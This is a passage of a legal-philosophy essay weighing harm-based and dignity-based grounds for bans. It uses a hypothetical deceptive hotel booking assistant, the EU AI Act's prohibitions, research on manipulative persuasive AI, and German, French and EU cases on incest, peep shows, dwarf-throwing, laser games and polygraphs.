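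The comparison is good, but the reply involves a large concession. Lamberton and colleagues accept that dignity may sometimes rank below scientific discovery or efficiency, which no one who considers it inviolable could accept. Surveys of felt respect would also miss the hotel guest, who never learned what the assistant did and would presumably report that the chain had treated her very well. Lamberton and colleagues do distinguish what users feel from what designers do to convey respect. Her complaint would have to rest on what the designers did, and a survey of guests can't supply the standard needed to judge that.

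In *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* (2025), Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, defends the word "dignity" on practical grounds. Green argues that complicated ideas should be defined rather than banished, and that dignity underpins the human rights system that governments built after 1945 to prevent atrocities. This is a reasonable case for keeping the word in treaties, but it doesn't show that dignity can settle what a booking assistant may do. Green also judges dignity by the harm it prevents, as Mill might have done.

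The *Patterns* critics' case is strongest against the unspecific uses of dignity they set out to criticise, and weaker against the object formula, which courts have applied for decades. One of the thirteen critics, Bernd Stahl, had already co-written a chapter, *Dignity* (Stahl, Schroeder and Rodrigues, 2023), which accepts that human rights advocates can sensibly put dignity first in extreme cases such as torture. Accepting the article's advice also doesn't commit anyone to the harm view. Someone could stop mentioning dignity and still want to ban the hotel chain's message because it bypassed the guest's autonomy.

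### Legal goods and the incest case

German criminal lawyers have their own version of the harm principle, the theory of legal goods (*Rechtsgutslehre*), which holds that criminal law may protect only "legal goods". Stuckenberg (2013), in *The Constitutional Deficiencies of the German Rechtsgutslehre*, quotes Claus Roxin's influential definition of these as the conditions a human being needs to exist and develop, such as life, health, liberty and property. Public morality and religious commandments are not legal goods, and the theory also rules out punishing people to protect them from themselves. It focuses on what a law protects rather than on Mill's question of whether conduct injures anyone, but the two approaches usually lead to the same answer.

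The theory had a good record after the Second World War. Reformers relied on it when parliament removed adultery, sodomy and blasphemy from the criminal code in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Its origins are less liberal, since Johann Birnbaum introduced the concept in 1834 to make room for punishing immorality. He wanted to get around an even stricter doctrine, under which criminal law could protect only legal rights.

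Most of the theory's supporters expected it to rule out section 173 of the German criminal code, which punishes sexual intercourse between biological siblings with up to two years in prison or a fine. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law after a complaint from a man with several prison sentences under it. The court's *Criminal liability of sibling incest is constitutional* (2008) lists three aims that together justified the law, all of them about harm: protecting the family from confused roles, protecting the weaker partner, and preventing genetic disease in children. The judges also held that the law did not invade the inviolable core of private life, because sex between siblings can affect the family, society and any children.

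They accepted thin evidence. They thought it "not far-fetched" that children of such relationships would struggle to find their place in the family, and they thought parliament could act on a risk of genetic damage that it could not rule out. They also gave some weight to the long-standing conviction that incest deserves punishment. According to the headnotes in Kudlich's commentary on the case, the theory of legal goods places no stricter limits on the aims of criminal laws than the constitution does. The elected legislature chooses what to protect.

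Frommel (2008), in *Geschwisterinzest bleibt strafbar!*, reports that the vote was seven to one. The dissenter, Winfried Hassemer, was the Court's vice-president and had prepared the case for the other judges. According to Stuckenberg, he was also the only criminal lawyer among them. Hassemer argued that the law did not fit its supposed aim of protecting families from damaging sexual relationships. It covered only intercourse, and only between a brother and a sister related by blood, although sexual relationships between adoptive or same-sex siblings could disrupt a family just as badly. Yet it also covered adult siblings who had already left home and had no family life to disrupt. He rejected the genetic aim outright, arguing that criminal law may not be used to prevent the birth of disabled children. He concluded that the law really protected moral attitudes, which criminal law may not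 do directly.

Most academic commentators sided with Hassemer. Stuckenberg also considers the majority's reasoning on incest very poor, but thinks the Court was right about the theory. He argues that calling something a legal good only records a decision that it deserves protection and gives no criterion for making that decision. Rueda and colleagues make nearly the same complaint about dignity. Stuckenberg also distinguishes what a legislature should not do from what it legally cannot do, and insists that a democratic parliament may pass bad laws so long as they are constitutional.

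That distinction limits what harm theorists lost in 2008. They can still try to persuade parliament to punish only harmful conduct, but they can't ask a German court to strike down a law merely because it protects no legal good. Someone who believes that a law violates human dignity is better placed, because the Basic Law requires parliament to respect dignity.

### Bans that presume harm

Eight bans in Article 5 of the AI Act have no harm threshold, which looks like a problem for the harm view. But a harm theorist can defend such a ban as a *conclusive presumption*: the legislature treats a practice as harmful in every case because it nearly always is, and doesn't let a firm prove otherwise. Harm then justifies the ban, as it justifies a speed limit, but doesn't have to be proved in each case.

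In *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, the Spanish lawyer García Majado reads all of Article 5 as presuming that the banned practices currently have no legally beneficial use, or at least none that leaves fundamental rights unharmed. A harm theorist needs a narrower claim, because a practice could infringe a right without injuring anyone. García Majado also distinguishes absolute bans, such as those on scraping faces and on recognising emotions at work, from relative ones, which apply only if a system has a certain purpose or effect. The presumption matters most for the absolute bans, because the authority does not have to prove any effect.

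Mill would have accepted presumptions of this kind. He wrote that if people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could rightly prohibit making and selling it. Since poison also has innocent uses, he preferred requiring sellers to label it and record each buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. For Mill, a ban on everyone was justified only if it would burden hardly any innocent people.

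Suppose that 100 employers use the same kind of software and that it harms the staff at 90 of them. An authority that has to prove harm each time might succeed against only 30 of those 90. A ban that requires no proof of harm reaches all 90, but also stops the ten employers who were hurting nobody. That is worthwhile if those ten lose little. But if the software harmed staff at only 40 of the 100 firms, the same ban would stop 60 harmless uses, and a harm theorist should prefer a narrower rule or proof in each case.

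A few shocking incidents can't support a conclusive presumption, because they show only that a practice sometimes does harm. The legislature needs evidence of how often the practice, as the law defines it, injures people and how badly. It also needs some idea of what the harmless uses are worth and whether a narrower rule could spare them. Hassemer's method is a useful check on the resulting ban. If the ban omits equally harmful conduct and covers conduct that endangers no one, harm probably wasn't the real reason for it.

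The ban on making intimate images of people without their consent easily meets this standard. The images have an obvious victim, few cases are harmless, and hardly anyone loses anything valuable when the law prevents such images.

The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education is harder to justify by harm. According to the AI Act's recitals, people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, so the systems are unreliable, and they could lead to unfavourable treatment where one side has much more power than the other. García Majado objects that the systems are no more reliable elsewhere, and that the imbalance of power is even greater at borders and in policing, where the European Parliament tried and failed to extend the ban. The objection has the same form as Hassemer's argument about adoptive siblings. Detecting a smuggler might be worth much more than detecting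 a bored employee, but that could justify the different treatment only if the systems worked, and according to the recitals they don't work well. The recitals also claim only that unfavourable treatment could happen, whereas a conclusive presumption needs evidence of how often it does.

Parliament should still be able to reconsider a presumption that firms can't rebut in court. The AI Act provides for this by requiring the European Commission to assess every year whether the list of bans needs changing. García Majado expects changes in both directions, since lawful practices may turn out to be harmful and technical progress may make banned ones safe. For instance, if emotion recognition became reliable, one of the main harm-based reasons for banning it would no longer apply.

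Presumptions also bring the two views closer together in the hotel case. Firms deceive customers to change what they buy, and customers will often do worse as a result, though not when the two hotels are equally good and cost the same. If studies confirmed that such deception often leaves customers worse off, a legislature concerned only with harm could ban deceptive booking messages altogether and fine the chain, without claiming that this guest lost anything. The harm theorist would accept the fine as necessary to keep the rule workable, while a Kantian would think the chain deserved it for what it did to her.

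### Injuries that are hard to show

The main objection to the harm view is that it overlooks injuries that are spread thinly, build up slowly or leave no trace. Mill was willing to accept some of these injuries. He thought society could bear the inconvenience of conduct that breaks no specific duty and hurts no identifiable person except the one who engages in it. But he was thinking of drinkers and spendthrifts, whose control over their own lives was at stake. A company that sends the same misleading message to a million people has a much weaker claim to be left alone.

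Small losses spread across many people are the easiest for a harm theorist to handle. If the hotel chain misled a million guests into paying 50 cents too much, no single guest would have reason to complain, but together they would lose €500,000. The harm principle allows a legislature to add up these losses.

The harm principle is harder to apply to harms that build up. One facial recognition camera changes little, but cameras on every street might keep people away from demonstrations, and no single operator would have caused this. Feinberg handles such cases with "mediating maxims", supplementary rules for applying the principle to harms that are minor, merely probable or the product of many people's conduct. For accumulating harms, he wants rules that neither permit everything nor prohibit everything. A legislature might, for example, limit the number of cameras. These additions deprive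 the principle of two of its main attractions. Feinberg concedes that with them it loses "all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality".

The most serious problem with requiring proof of harm is that some injuries go unmeasured. Nobody keeps a record of people who stayed away from a demonstration because of the cameras, and a guest who never learns of a deception can't report it. García Majado notes that the harm of a new practice is always easier to show once people are using it. If a legislature has to wait for proof, the public bears the risk while researchers collect data, and some practices may leave little of it.

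A harm theorist can respond by requiring less evidence when the possible injury is grave or hard to reverse. The incest case shows why this is dangerous. A parliament that needs only a risk it can't rule out will find one for almost anything it dislikes. A better response is to base the standard of proof on whose freedom is restricted. A state that wants to imprison adults for what they do in their bedrooms should need strong evidence of harm. It could reasonably act on weaker evidence to restrict a hotel chain's marketing software or the cameras of its own police.

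## The middle view: a wrong done to someone's judgement is itself a harm

On the middle view, the hotel chain harmed its guest by interfering with her judgement, however well the weekend turned out. Supporters of the dignity view and the harm view, by contrast, can agree that the chain did her no harm and disagree only about whether the lack of harm matters. If the middle view is right, a legislature that bans the trick both prevents harm and protects dignity.

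The standard example in this debate comes from *Beyond the Harm Principle*, a 2006 article in which the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines letting himself into someone's empty home and sleeping in their bed. He doesn't damage the lock or wear out the mattress, he leaves no hair or lint behind, and the owner never finds out. Ripstein writes, "By any ordinary understanding of harm, I do you no harm" (quoted in Healey 2017, *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*). Yet hardly anyone doubts that he wrongs the owner or that the state may forbid such visits.

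Ripstein concludes that liberals should replace the harm principle with the "sovereignty principle", which comes from Mill's own remark that each individual is sovereign over their body and mind. On this principle the state may punish the napper because he used a home that someone else had the right to control, whether or not he left a mark. This is close to the dignity view, since the wrong doesn't depend on consequences.

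A harm theorist can reply that the napper did set back an interest of the owner's, the interest in deciding who uses the house. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, reads Feinberg as holding that even an unnoticed trespasser, who crosses a field without leaving a trace and seems to do no harm, adversely affects an interest of the landowner. If people have an interest in controlling their land, they presumably also have one in controlling their decisions, and the hotel chain set that interest back.

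A defender of this view could invent an interest to fit any wrong. The philosopher David Owens suggested that people have an interest in its being wrong for others to use their property without permission. Healey compares this to claiming that a singer wrongs a man on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because he has an "interest" in her not singing. Citing that interest explains nothing unless we can see how the singing makes his life worse. An interest in control is more believable, because people plainly care who enters their homes, and Healey has some sympathy for it. But he suspects that our conviction that the napper acts wrongly doesn't depend on finding an interest that the nap sets back.

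Healey points to another option, in which people's interests justify a rule rather than each application of it. People have interests in privacy and autonomy, so they can reasonably reject a rule that lets strangers sleep in their beds. The napper wrongs the owner by violating what the owner can legitimately expect of others, even if the nap sets back none of the owner's interests. A speed limit is justified in much the same way, except that a driver who speeds on an empty road wrongs nobody in particular.

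Whether the hotel guest was harmed also depends on which of Edwards's three comparisons one uses. She is no worse off than she was before the offer, since she now has a good room. She is also no worse off than she would have been without the trick, because the other hotel was just as good. But she is worse off than she was entitled to be, because she was entitled to choose on true information. The middle view depends on this last comparison. Some philosophers instead count something as harm only if it reduces a person's prospects in life, by removing valuable opportunities or the ability to use them. On that view, airport staff who frisk a traveller usually inflict an indignity but no harm, and the hotel chain did much the same to its guest.

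### Dignity as social standing

One way to join the two views is to define dignity as something that other people can damage. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron did this in defending laws against hate speech. A review of his book *The Harm in Hate Speech* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his definition of dignity as "one's status as a member of society in good standing". In his 2009 lectures, *Dignity and Defamation*, Waldron describes hate speech as defamation of a group. It attacks its victims' standing as equals and erodes a public good, the assurance that everyone can live without fear of discrimination or violence. A single poster telling a minority that they don't belong may change little, but in a town full of such posters, members of that minority lose that assurance.

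Critics of dignity in AI ethics have asked how anything could damage a worth that people have unconditionally. Waldron's kind of dignity avoids this problem because it is a social fact, which people can lose. But claims about it then need evidence, as claims about other social facts do. *Hate Speech, Dignity and Self-Respect*, a reply to Waldron, objects that people's standing has many sources besides what others say about them. It adds that if dignity also helps to justify freedom of speech, Waldron has to balance the speakers' dignity against that of their targets. German doctrine forbids this sort of weighing, so dignity as Waldron defines it is harder to treat as absolute.

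Loss of social standing fits public degradation best. A low social score that landlords and employers can see lowers someone's standing fairly literally. Loss of standing fits the hotel case badly, because neither the guest nor her friends know that the chain fooled her, so nobody thinks less of her. The harm of secret manipulation has to lie somewhere else.

### Autonomy harms in privacy law

American privacy lawyers have a practical reason to want a broad concept of harm, because federal courts hear a claim for damages only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that 6,332 people could not sue in federal court over credit files that misleadingly marked them as possible matches with a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Court reasoned that the label had not injured them because the credit agency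 had not sent those files to any business.

Citron and Solove (2021) argue in *Privacy Harms* that courts should recognise a broader list of injuries, which they group under seven headings. One heading is autonomy harm, which includes manipulation and the loss of control over personal information. Recognising such harm has precedent in American courts, which have long awarded damages for "dignitary" injuries that leave no physical trace, for example when one person spits at another.

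Their other response is that courts should often not ask about harm at all, because it is irrelevant to the purpose of the lawsuit. If the purpose is to deter a company from breaking the law, what this plaintiff lost makes little difference. That argument is probably stronger than the list, but it also makes the list less necessary, because a lawyer who can persuade a court to drop the harm requirement doesn't need to describe a loss of control as harm.

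Some privacy scholars want to keep the concept narrow. Calo, in *Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, argues that a privacy violation and a privacy harm can each occur without the other, and wants a limiting principle to identify cases where another value, such as autonomy or equality, is more directly at stake. The hotel guest's complaint is a good example, because although the chain used her data, she would object to how it influenced her decision.

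### Process harm and outcome harm

The terms *process harm* and *outcome harm* come from research on persuasive AI. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google, divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade how people make decisions.

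Outcome harm is the damage that follows from persuasion, whether rational or manipulative. An AI system might use good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. Process harm is the damage that manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy or thinking. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, provided that the person can understand it. A barrage of technical terms that the listener can't follow would be manipulation, even if it looked like an argument.

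In practice the two kinds of persuasion mix. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites real health benefits and also shames clients about their bodies. They find little process harm in personalisation itself, since reminding someone with a history of burnout to take a break can be considerate. But personalisation makes manipulation more effective, for instance when a system frightens someone who is already anxious. By this standard, it was acceptable for the booking assistant to remember its customer, but wrong to use what it remembered to choose a lie and tell it when she was tired.

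They give five reasons for concentrating on process harm. Long, two-way conversations let a system adjust its manipulation gradually. Hardly anyone defends manipulation, whereas people disagree more about which outcomes are harmful, since advice to count calories helps one person and endangers another who is already underweight. Researchers can study the process without accounting for everything else that affects an outcome. Manipulation also tends to lead to bad decisions. Finally, technology companies have mostly worked on outcomes so far.

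A strict harm theorist could accept nearly all of this, because none of the five reasons requires process harm to matter in itself. If manipulation tends to lead to bad decisions, process harm is worth detecting as an early warning, much as a doctor treats high blood pressure before it causes a stroke. To support the claim that process harm matters in itself, El-Sayed and colleagues rely on philosophers who hold that manipulation is wrong because it fails to respect a person's autonomy. They attribute the idea that manipulation always does some harm to "many accounts" and don't argue for it.

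### What is wrong with manipulation

Those philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. On their account, it is wrong because people cannot resist or allow for an influence they don't know about, so the decision is no longer fully their own.

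In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects that manipulation is sometimes overt. A man who sulks until his partner cancels her plans isn't hiding anything, and she may know what he is doing and give in anyway.

Robert Noggle's account covers the sulker. Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake, which may be a false belief or an inappropriate feeling or desire, such as guilt over nothing. He treats manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it, as when someone tricks a drunk friend out of his car keys.

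Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators are at fault because they don't choose their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. They may use a true statement or a false one, depending on what works. Klenk first called this carelessness but now calls it indifference. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the earlier term misled readers, because a manipulator can plan with great care.

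The hotel chain's false message is manipulation on all three accounts. Listing the emptier hotel first is a harder case. The customer didn't know the reason for the order, so the influence was hidden, but whether it exploited a weakness is less clear. The order hardly led her into a mistake, because the hotels were equally good. But the chain was certainly indifferent to her reasons, since it chose the order to fill rooms. Klenk's account therefore covers conduct that Noggle's might not, but it also seems to cover many advertising jingles.

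Klenk's account also fits the middle view least well. If manipulation is a kind of negligence, it may do no damage, just as a negligent driver may hit nobody. The manipulator would be at fault even if the other person ignored the attempt and reasoned well. On the other two accounts, successful manipulation affects the victim's decision, which is easier to describe as harm.

In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes both kinds of objection. According to a description of the book, he argues that manipulation compromises freedom and personal agency and also threatens well-being. The book opens with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Sunstein recounts that some users saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, because the company wanted to know whether this would change the emotions they displayed, and that it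 did so slightly. Any outcome harm would have to lie in a tiny change of mood spread over hundreds of thousands of people, but the complaint that Facebook experimented on its users' feelings without telling them doesn't depend on the size of the change.

### Whether the harm principle still excludes anything

If every violation of a right counts as harm, the harm principle may no longer restrain legislatures, because they can always say they are protecting a right. Edwards reports a dilemma that the criminal law theorist Antony Duff posed about cases like the nap. Defenders of the principle can widen their definition of harm to include the nap, which makes the principle "vacuous", or they can admit an exception, which means the principle is no longer a strict limit.

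Supporters of the middle view can answer that they have widened the idea of harm only a little. A man who eats pork in a country that finds pork revolting doesn't bypass anybody's judgement, so the bans Mill mainly opposed are still ruled out. Anyone who alleges process harm has to say whose decision suffered and how. This is a good answer, but it depends heavily on how manipulation is defined. If the definition were loose enough, Mill's prohibition campaigner could have rightly complained that a brightly lit pub exploits a weakness in drinkers' judgement.

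Edwards thinks that harm theorists can escape the dilemma without widening what counts as harm. On the version of the harm principle he defends, the state may criminalise conduct only if doing so would probably prevent some harm. That harm need not come from the particular act being punished. If one country banned all trespass and another banned only harmful trespass, more people in the second would nap in houses they believed to be empty, and some would be wrong. Other people would spend money on better locks or enjoy their homes less. Banning even harmless naps would therefore prevent harm.

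Hamish Stewart argues in *The Limits of the Harm Principle* (2010) that this kind of reasoning permits far too much, because it counts the fear and anxiety of people who are not direct victims. In Stewart's example, which Edwards discusses, the thought of others drinking carrot juice traumatises enough people that a ban would prevent harm. Edwards replies that one can also require the conduct to be wrong, and drinking carrot juice is not. Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, likewise concludes that a sound principle must draw on two independent ideas, harm and interference with sovereignty. Sovereignty alone would poorly explain why the law protects people who cannot run their own lives.

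Keeping wrongs and harms separate seems better than stretching the word "harm" to cover both. The hotel chain wronged its guest by deceiving her, and a ban on false booking messages would probably save other customers money. Together these facts support a ban without any claim that this guest lost something. The drawback is that a form of deception that never led to harm would stay legal, though supporters of the dignity view and of the middle view would both want to ban it.

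### Whether measuring process harm gives up dignity

A dignity theorist has the opposite worry. Suppose a booking assistant sends a false message to 100 customers and changes the decisions of three, while a competitor's assistant changes the decisions of six. If process harm is a quantity, the first assistant does half as much of it. But on a Kantian view, its owner wronged all 100 customers by trying to deceive them, however many fell for it. El-Sayed and colleagues partly adopt this position, since their definition covers outputs that are likely to degrade a decision, whether or not they succeed. But they also cite Noggle's view that other considerations can outweigh the wrong, which someone who considers dignity inviolable can't accept.

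Supporters of the middle view can reply that measuring a wrong doesn't mean it can be traded against benefits. Germany's Constitutional Court heard psychiatric evidence about life sentences and still held that every prisoner must have some chance of release, even those who were coping well. Counting how often an assistant lies shows what it does, and a dignity theorist needs that information too.

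The reply works for counting, but not for deciding how much manipulation to tolerate. A regulator that accepts three deceived customers in 100, or weighs them against cheaper rooms for everyone else, is treating dignity as one consideration among several. Some harm theorists would welcome that. In *Autonomy v Autonomy in Information*, which discusses the inferences companies draw from consumer data, Aggarwal (2024) warns that protecting people from intrinsic harms can squander later benefits, and suggests regulating harmful uses of data instead.

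A dignity theorist who refused to tolerate any process harm would have to ban almost every chatbot, since all of them mislead someone occasionally. A more sensible approach would distinguish what a company designs its system to do from what the system does despite the company's efforts. The hotel chain used its customers by building an assistant that lies to them, whereas a company whose assistant sometimes gets the number of free rooms wrong has not used anyone. A regulator could weigh those errors against the assistant's benefits while keeping the rule against deliberate deception.

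## Whether consent removes the objection

Suppose the hotel guest had ticked a box agreeing to "personalised persuasion". On the harm view, free consent usually removes the objection. Feinberg counts a setback as harm only if it also wrongs someone, and a person isn't normally wronged by something they agreed to. A boxer who loses two teeth in a fair fight is worse off, but he accepted that risk, so the harm principle gives the state no reason to stop the fight.

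Consent does not always remove the objection. Two duellists may agree to shoot at each other, but they can't consent on behalf of passers-by. Consent must also be genuine. Mill thought a bystander would be justified in pulling a man back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Feinberg calls this kind of intervention soft paternalism. The more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more evidence he wants that it is voluntary.

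Mill's hardest case was a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill would not enforce the contract, because the man would be using his freedom to give up that freedom. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of *On Liberty*, since the man harms only himself and has consented. A soft paternalist can explain the refusal more easily, because courts can hardly ever be sure that someone understood and freely accepted a lifetime of obedience.

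The guest's box is a much simpler case. She agreed to persuasion, but the chain lied to her, so she never consented to what it did. Supporters of the harm view and the dignity view can agree on that. Supporters of the dignity view disagree among themselves about the difficult cases, in which people know exactly what they are agreeing to.

### Dignity as constraint and as empowerment

In *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001), the legal scholars Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword distinguish two conceptions of dignity. Under *dignity as empowerment*, people have dignity because they can direct their own lives, so respecting it means respecting their choices. Under *dignity as constraint*, nobody may give up their dignity, and society may defend it even against the person whose dignity is at stake. Beyleveld and Brownsword favour empowerment.

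Kant can be cited on both sides of this question. The lender in his example of a false promise is wronged because he had no chance to agree to what the borrower was really doing, which suggests consent matters a great deal. But Kant also believed that people owe duties to themselves. He condemned suicide and even thought it wrong to sell a tooth for transplanting into someone else's mouth.

German lawyers usually say that no one can waive their dignity. This rule needn't restrict people's choices. A patient who agrees to an operation keeps her right to bodily integrity and exercises it by permitting the surgeon to cut. Similarly, someone could hold that dignity can't be waived but that consent often determines whether anyone has violated it. The disagreement is about whether some treatment is degrading even when a well-informed adult has freely chosen it.

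### Peep shows

In German peep shows of the 1970s, customers in separate booths paid to watch a naked woman on a stage through a window. Operators needed a licence, which the authorities had to refuse if the show was immoral. In 1981 the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for such disputes, held that peep shows were immoral because they violated the women's dignity.

*Peepshow (Lösungsvorschlag)*, a model answer for law students (Grupp, Stelkens and Hellmich, 2026), sets out the reasoning. The organiser markets the woman without regard to her as a person, much as a vending machine offers goods. She can't see the customers, and each of them uses her as a mere object of stimulation. Her consent doesn't matter, because dignity is also an objective value whose importance extends beyond any one person.

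Courts had to explain why they tolerated similar businesses. Grupp and colleagues justify treating striptease differently on the ground that it is a kind of dance and lacks the vending-machine effect. In pornography, the film separates the woman from the viewer. A prostitute chooses her customers and therefore remains an acting subject.

The comparison with prostitution weakens the case for ignoring consent. If a peep show is degrading because the performer can't see her customers or turn them away, the authorities could have required clear glass and a button to close the window instead of refusing the licence. She would then have kept her work and had more control over it.

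In 1986 the Bavarian higher administrative court used another argument for the ban, that peep shows encourage people to see all women as objects for sale. A performer can't consent on behalf of other women, so her consent doesn't remove this objection. A harm theorist could also accept it as a reason for a ban, but the authorities would need evidence that peep shows affect men's behaviour in this way.

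In 1990 the Federal Administrative Court changed its reasoning and justified the ban by the moral feelings of most of the population. That made the ban easier to defend against the objection that the women had consented, since public disapproval doesn't depend on their consent. But this is the legal moralism that Mill and Feinberg reject, and the justification holds only as long as the public disapproves. In 2002 the same court endorsed its 1981 reasoning again.

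By then the law on sex work had moved towards empowerment. In 2000 Berlin's administrative court refused to treat dignity as a ground for acting against prostitutes who had freely chosen the work. A year later parliament gave prostitutes an enforceable right to their pay. Grupp and colleagues still conclude that a peep-show ban is constitutional, but they describe the case law as highly contested and tell students that the opposite answer is defensible.

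### Dwarf-throwing

In July 1991, Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began appearing in shows where discotheque customers threw him a short distance onto an air bed. He wore protective gear. That October, the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned one of these shows, and Wackenheim and his employer went to court.

They won at first in the administrative court in Versailles, which held that even if the show was degrading, a mayor could ban it only if particular local circumstances created a risk to public order. A court in Marseille annulled a similar ban in Aix-en-Provence because it found that the show didn't violate dignity.

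In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, sided with the mayor. It held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, which mayors have the power to protect. The court found that the show violated dignity by its very purpose, because it used a person with a physical disability, presented as such, as a projectile. It made no difference that the organisers had taken safety precautions or that Wackenheim took part freely and for pay. The court overturned the Marseille ruling on the same day. According to the programme for a conference marking the judgment's thirtieth anniversary (Morsang-sur-Orge, 2025), the judgment was the first in which French judges treated dignity as part of public order.

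Dignity gave mayors a stronger ground for a ban than morality did. In *Commune d'Arcueil* (1997), the Conseil d'État struck down a town's ban on all advertising for erotic chat services, holding that immorality could not justify the ban without particular local circumstances. The town also invoked dignity but offered nothing in support, so that argument failed too. A French mayor can therefore use dignity to justify a ban even without such circumstances and despite the consent of the people involved, but must support the claim that dignity is at stake.

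Wackenheim took his case to the UN Human Rights Committee. In *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), he argued that the ban itself violated his dignity, because dignity consists in having a job and there was no work for dwarfs in France. He had been unemployed since his employer gave up the shows. His lawyer asked whether mayors would now become censors of public morality. The French government replied that it would be shocking to abandon a basic principle because of one man's material circumstances when doing so would harm the community he belonged to.

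The Committee found no violation, but its decision is a weaker precedent for overriding consent than it first appears, because it didn't decide whether someone may consent to degrading treatment. It dismissed most of the complaints on procedural grounds and examined only whether the ban discriminated against people with dwarfism. It concluded that there was an objective reason for applying the ban only to them, since only they could be thrown. It also accepted that France had shown the ban to be necessary for public order, in which dignity plays a part.

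*"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency*, an Inter Gentes commentary on the case, describes a tension between human rights based on dignity and human rights based on agency. This contrast places dignity only on the mayor's side, although Wackenheim also appealed to it. In Beyleveld and Brownsword's terms, he was defending dignity as empowerment.

The best argument for the ban concerns other people with dwarfism. When a circus fires a performer of average height from a cannon, the audience admires the performer's nerve, whereas dwarf-throwing makes a joke of the performer's disability. The shows might therefore lower the standing of people who never agreed to take part, the kind of injury Waldron sees in hate speech. If so, the state can ban them without claiming to understand Wackenheim's dignity better than he does. But the state would need some evidence that the shows have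 this effect. And if Wackenheim lost his living to protect the standing of others, he would seem to have a good claim to compensation.

### The laser game in Bonn

The next case had no performer to protect. In August 1994 the company Omega opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired laser guns shaped like sub-machine guns at sensors, some of which were on other players' jackets. In September the police authority banned games in which people "played at killing" each other and threatened a fine of 10,000 marks for every game. It said the game trivialised violence and offended against fundamental values prevailing in public opinion.

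Trüe's *Introduction to EU Law* reprints the European Court of Justice's judgment, which includes the German judges' view of the game. The Federal Administrative Court thought the game violated dignity because it might awaken or strengthen in the players themselves an attitude that denies other people's right to respect. It did not think that players degraded their opponents. It added that no one can waive a constitutional principle of this rank for entertainment.

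The ban on laser games is the clearest example of dignity as constraint, because nobody could name a victim, willing or unwilling. A harm theorist would ask whether people who play these games go on to treat others worse. They might, but the order relied on public opinion instead.

The dispute reached the European Court because Omega used equipment from a British company, which sold it lawfully in the United Kingdom. The ban therefore restricted the freedom to provide services across borders. The German judges asked whether a member state could impose such a restriction only if all member states shared the legal idea behind it.

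The Advocate General, an independent adviser to the European Court of Justice, thought that no common view was necessary, and the judges agreed in *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-36/02* (2004). EU law also protects human dignity, and Germany could protect it more strictly than Britain did. There must still be a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, but the judges left national authorities some discretion in deciding what counts as one.

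The two courts differed over proportionality. The German judges thought dignity was so important that they would not need to ask whether the ban was proportionate. The European judges did ask, and Trüe's text of the judgment shows that they found the ban proportionate because it covered only the version of the game with human targets. In EU law, then, dignity justified restricting a business, but only as far as necessary.

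*Omega* let each country apply its own conception of dignity, but Article 5 of the AI Act imposes the same bans on every member state, including those that would have allowed the laser game. That is a reason to be cautious about reading the German or French doctrine on consent into the Act's references to dignity.

### Suspects who want to take a lie-detector test

German law on questioning suspects offers a better argument for disregarding consent. Section 136a of the code of criminal procedure, which parliament added in 1950, protects a suspect's freedom to decide what to say. It forbids ill-treatment, exhaustion, physical interference, drugs, torment, deception and hypnosis, as well as certain threats and promises. It also forbids anything that impairs a suspect's memory or understanding. These prohibitions apply even if the suspect agrees, and a court may not use the resulting statement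 even if the suspect wants it to.

An innocent woman who hopes hypnosis will help her remember where she was on the night of a crime might find a rule that ignores her consent insulting. But suppose the police have ten suspects and nine agree to hypnosis. The tenth can hardly refuse without looking guilty, even if the judge tells everyone that suspects have the right to refuse. A rule that ignores consent protects the tenth suspect's choice by removing the pressure to agree. Supporters of dignity as empowerment can therefore accept the rule, and so can harm theorists, because the nine suspects' agreement affects the tenth.

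The same argument applies to emotion recognition at work, which the AI Act bans without an exception for consent. An employee might sincerely not mind having software read her face. But if most of her colleagues also agreed, the few who refused would have to explain their refusal to their manager.

In 1954 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, extended this reasoning to the polygraph, a lie detector that records signs such as breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. It held that courts could not use polygraphs even with the suspect's agreement. The judges thought the test extracted answers from the unconscious that suspects could not control, violating both their dignity and Section 136a. In their view, a suspect had to remain a participant in the proceedings rather than become their object.

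The Federal Constitutional Court took a similar view in 1981, when a convicted man complained that the courts had refused him a polygraph test. The Constitutional Court objected that the test reduced a person to an appendage of a machine, and it doubted that a man facing a long prison sentence could freely choose whether to take one. Grupp and colleagues cite this decision for the principle that dignity cannot be waived, but the doubt about free choice is a different argument. It concerns whether the man consented, which also matters to a harm theorist.

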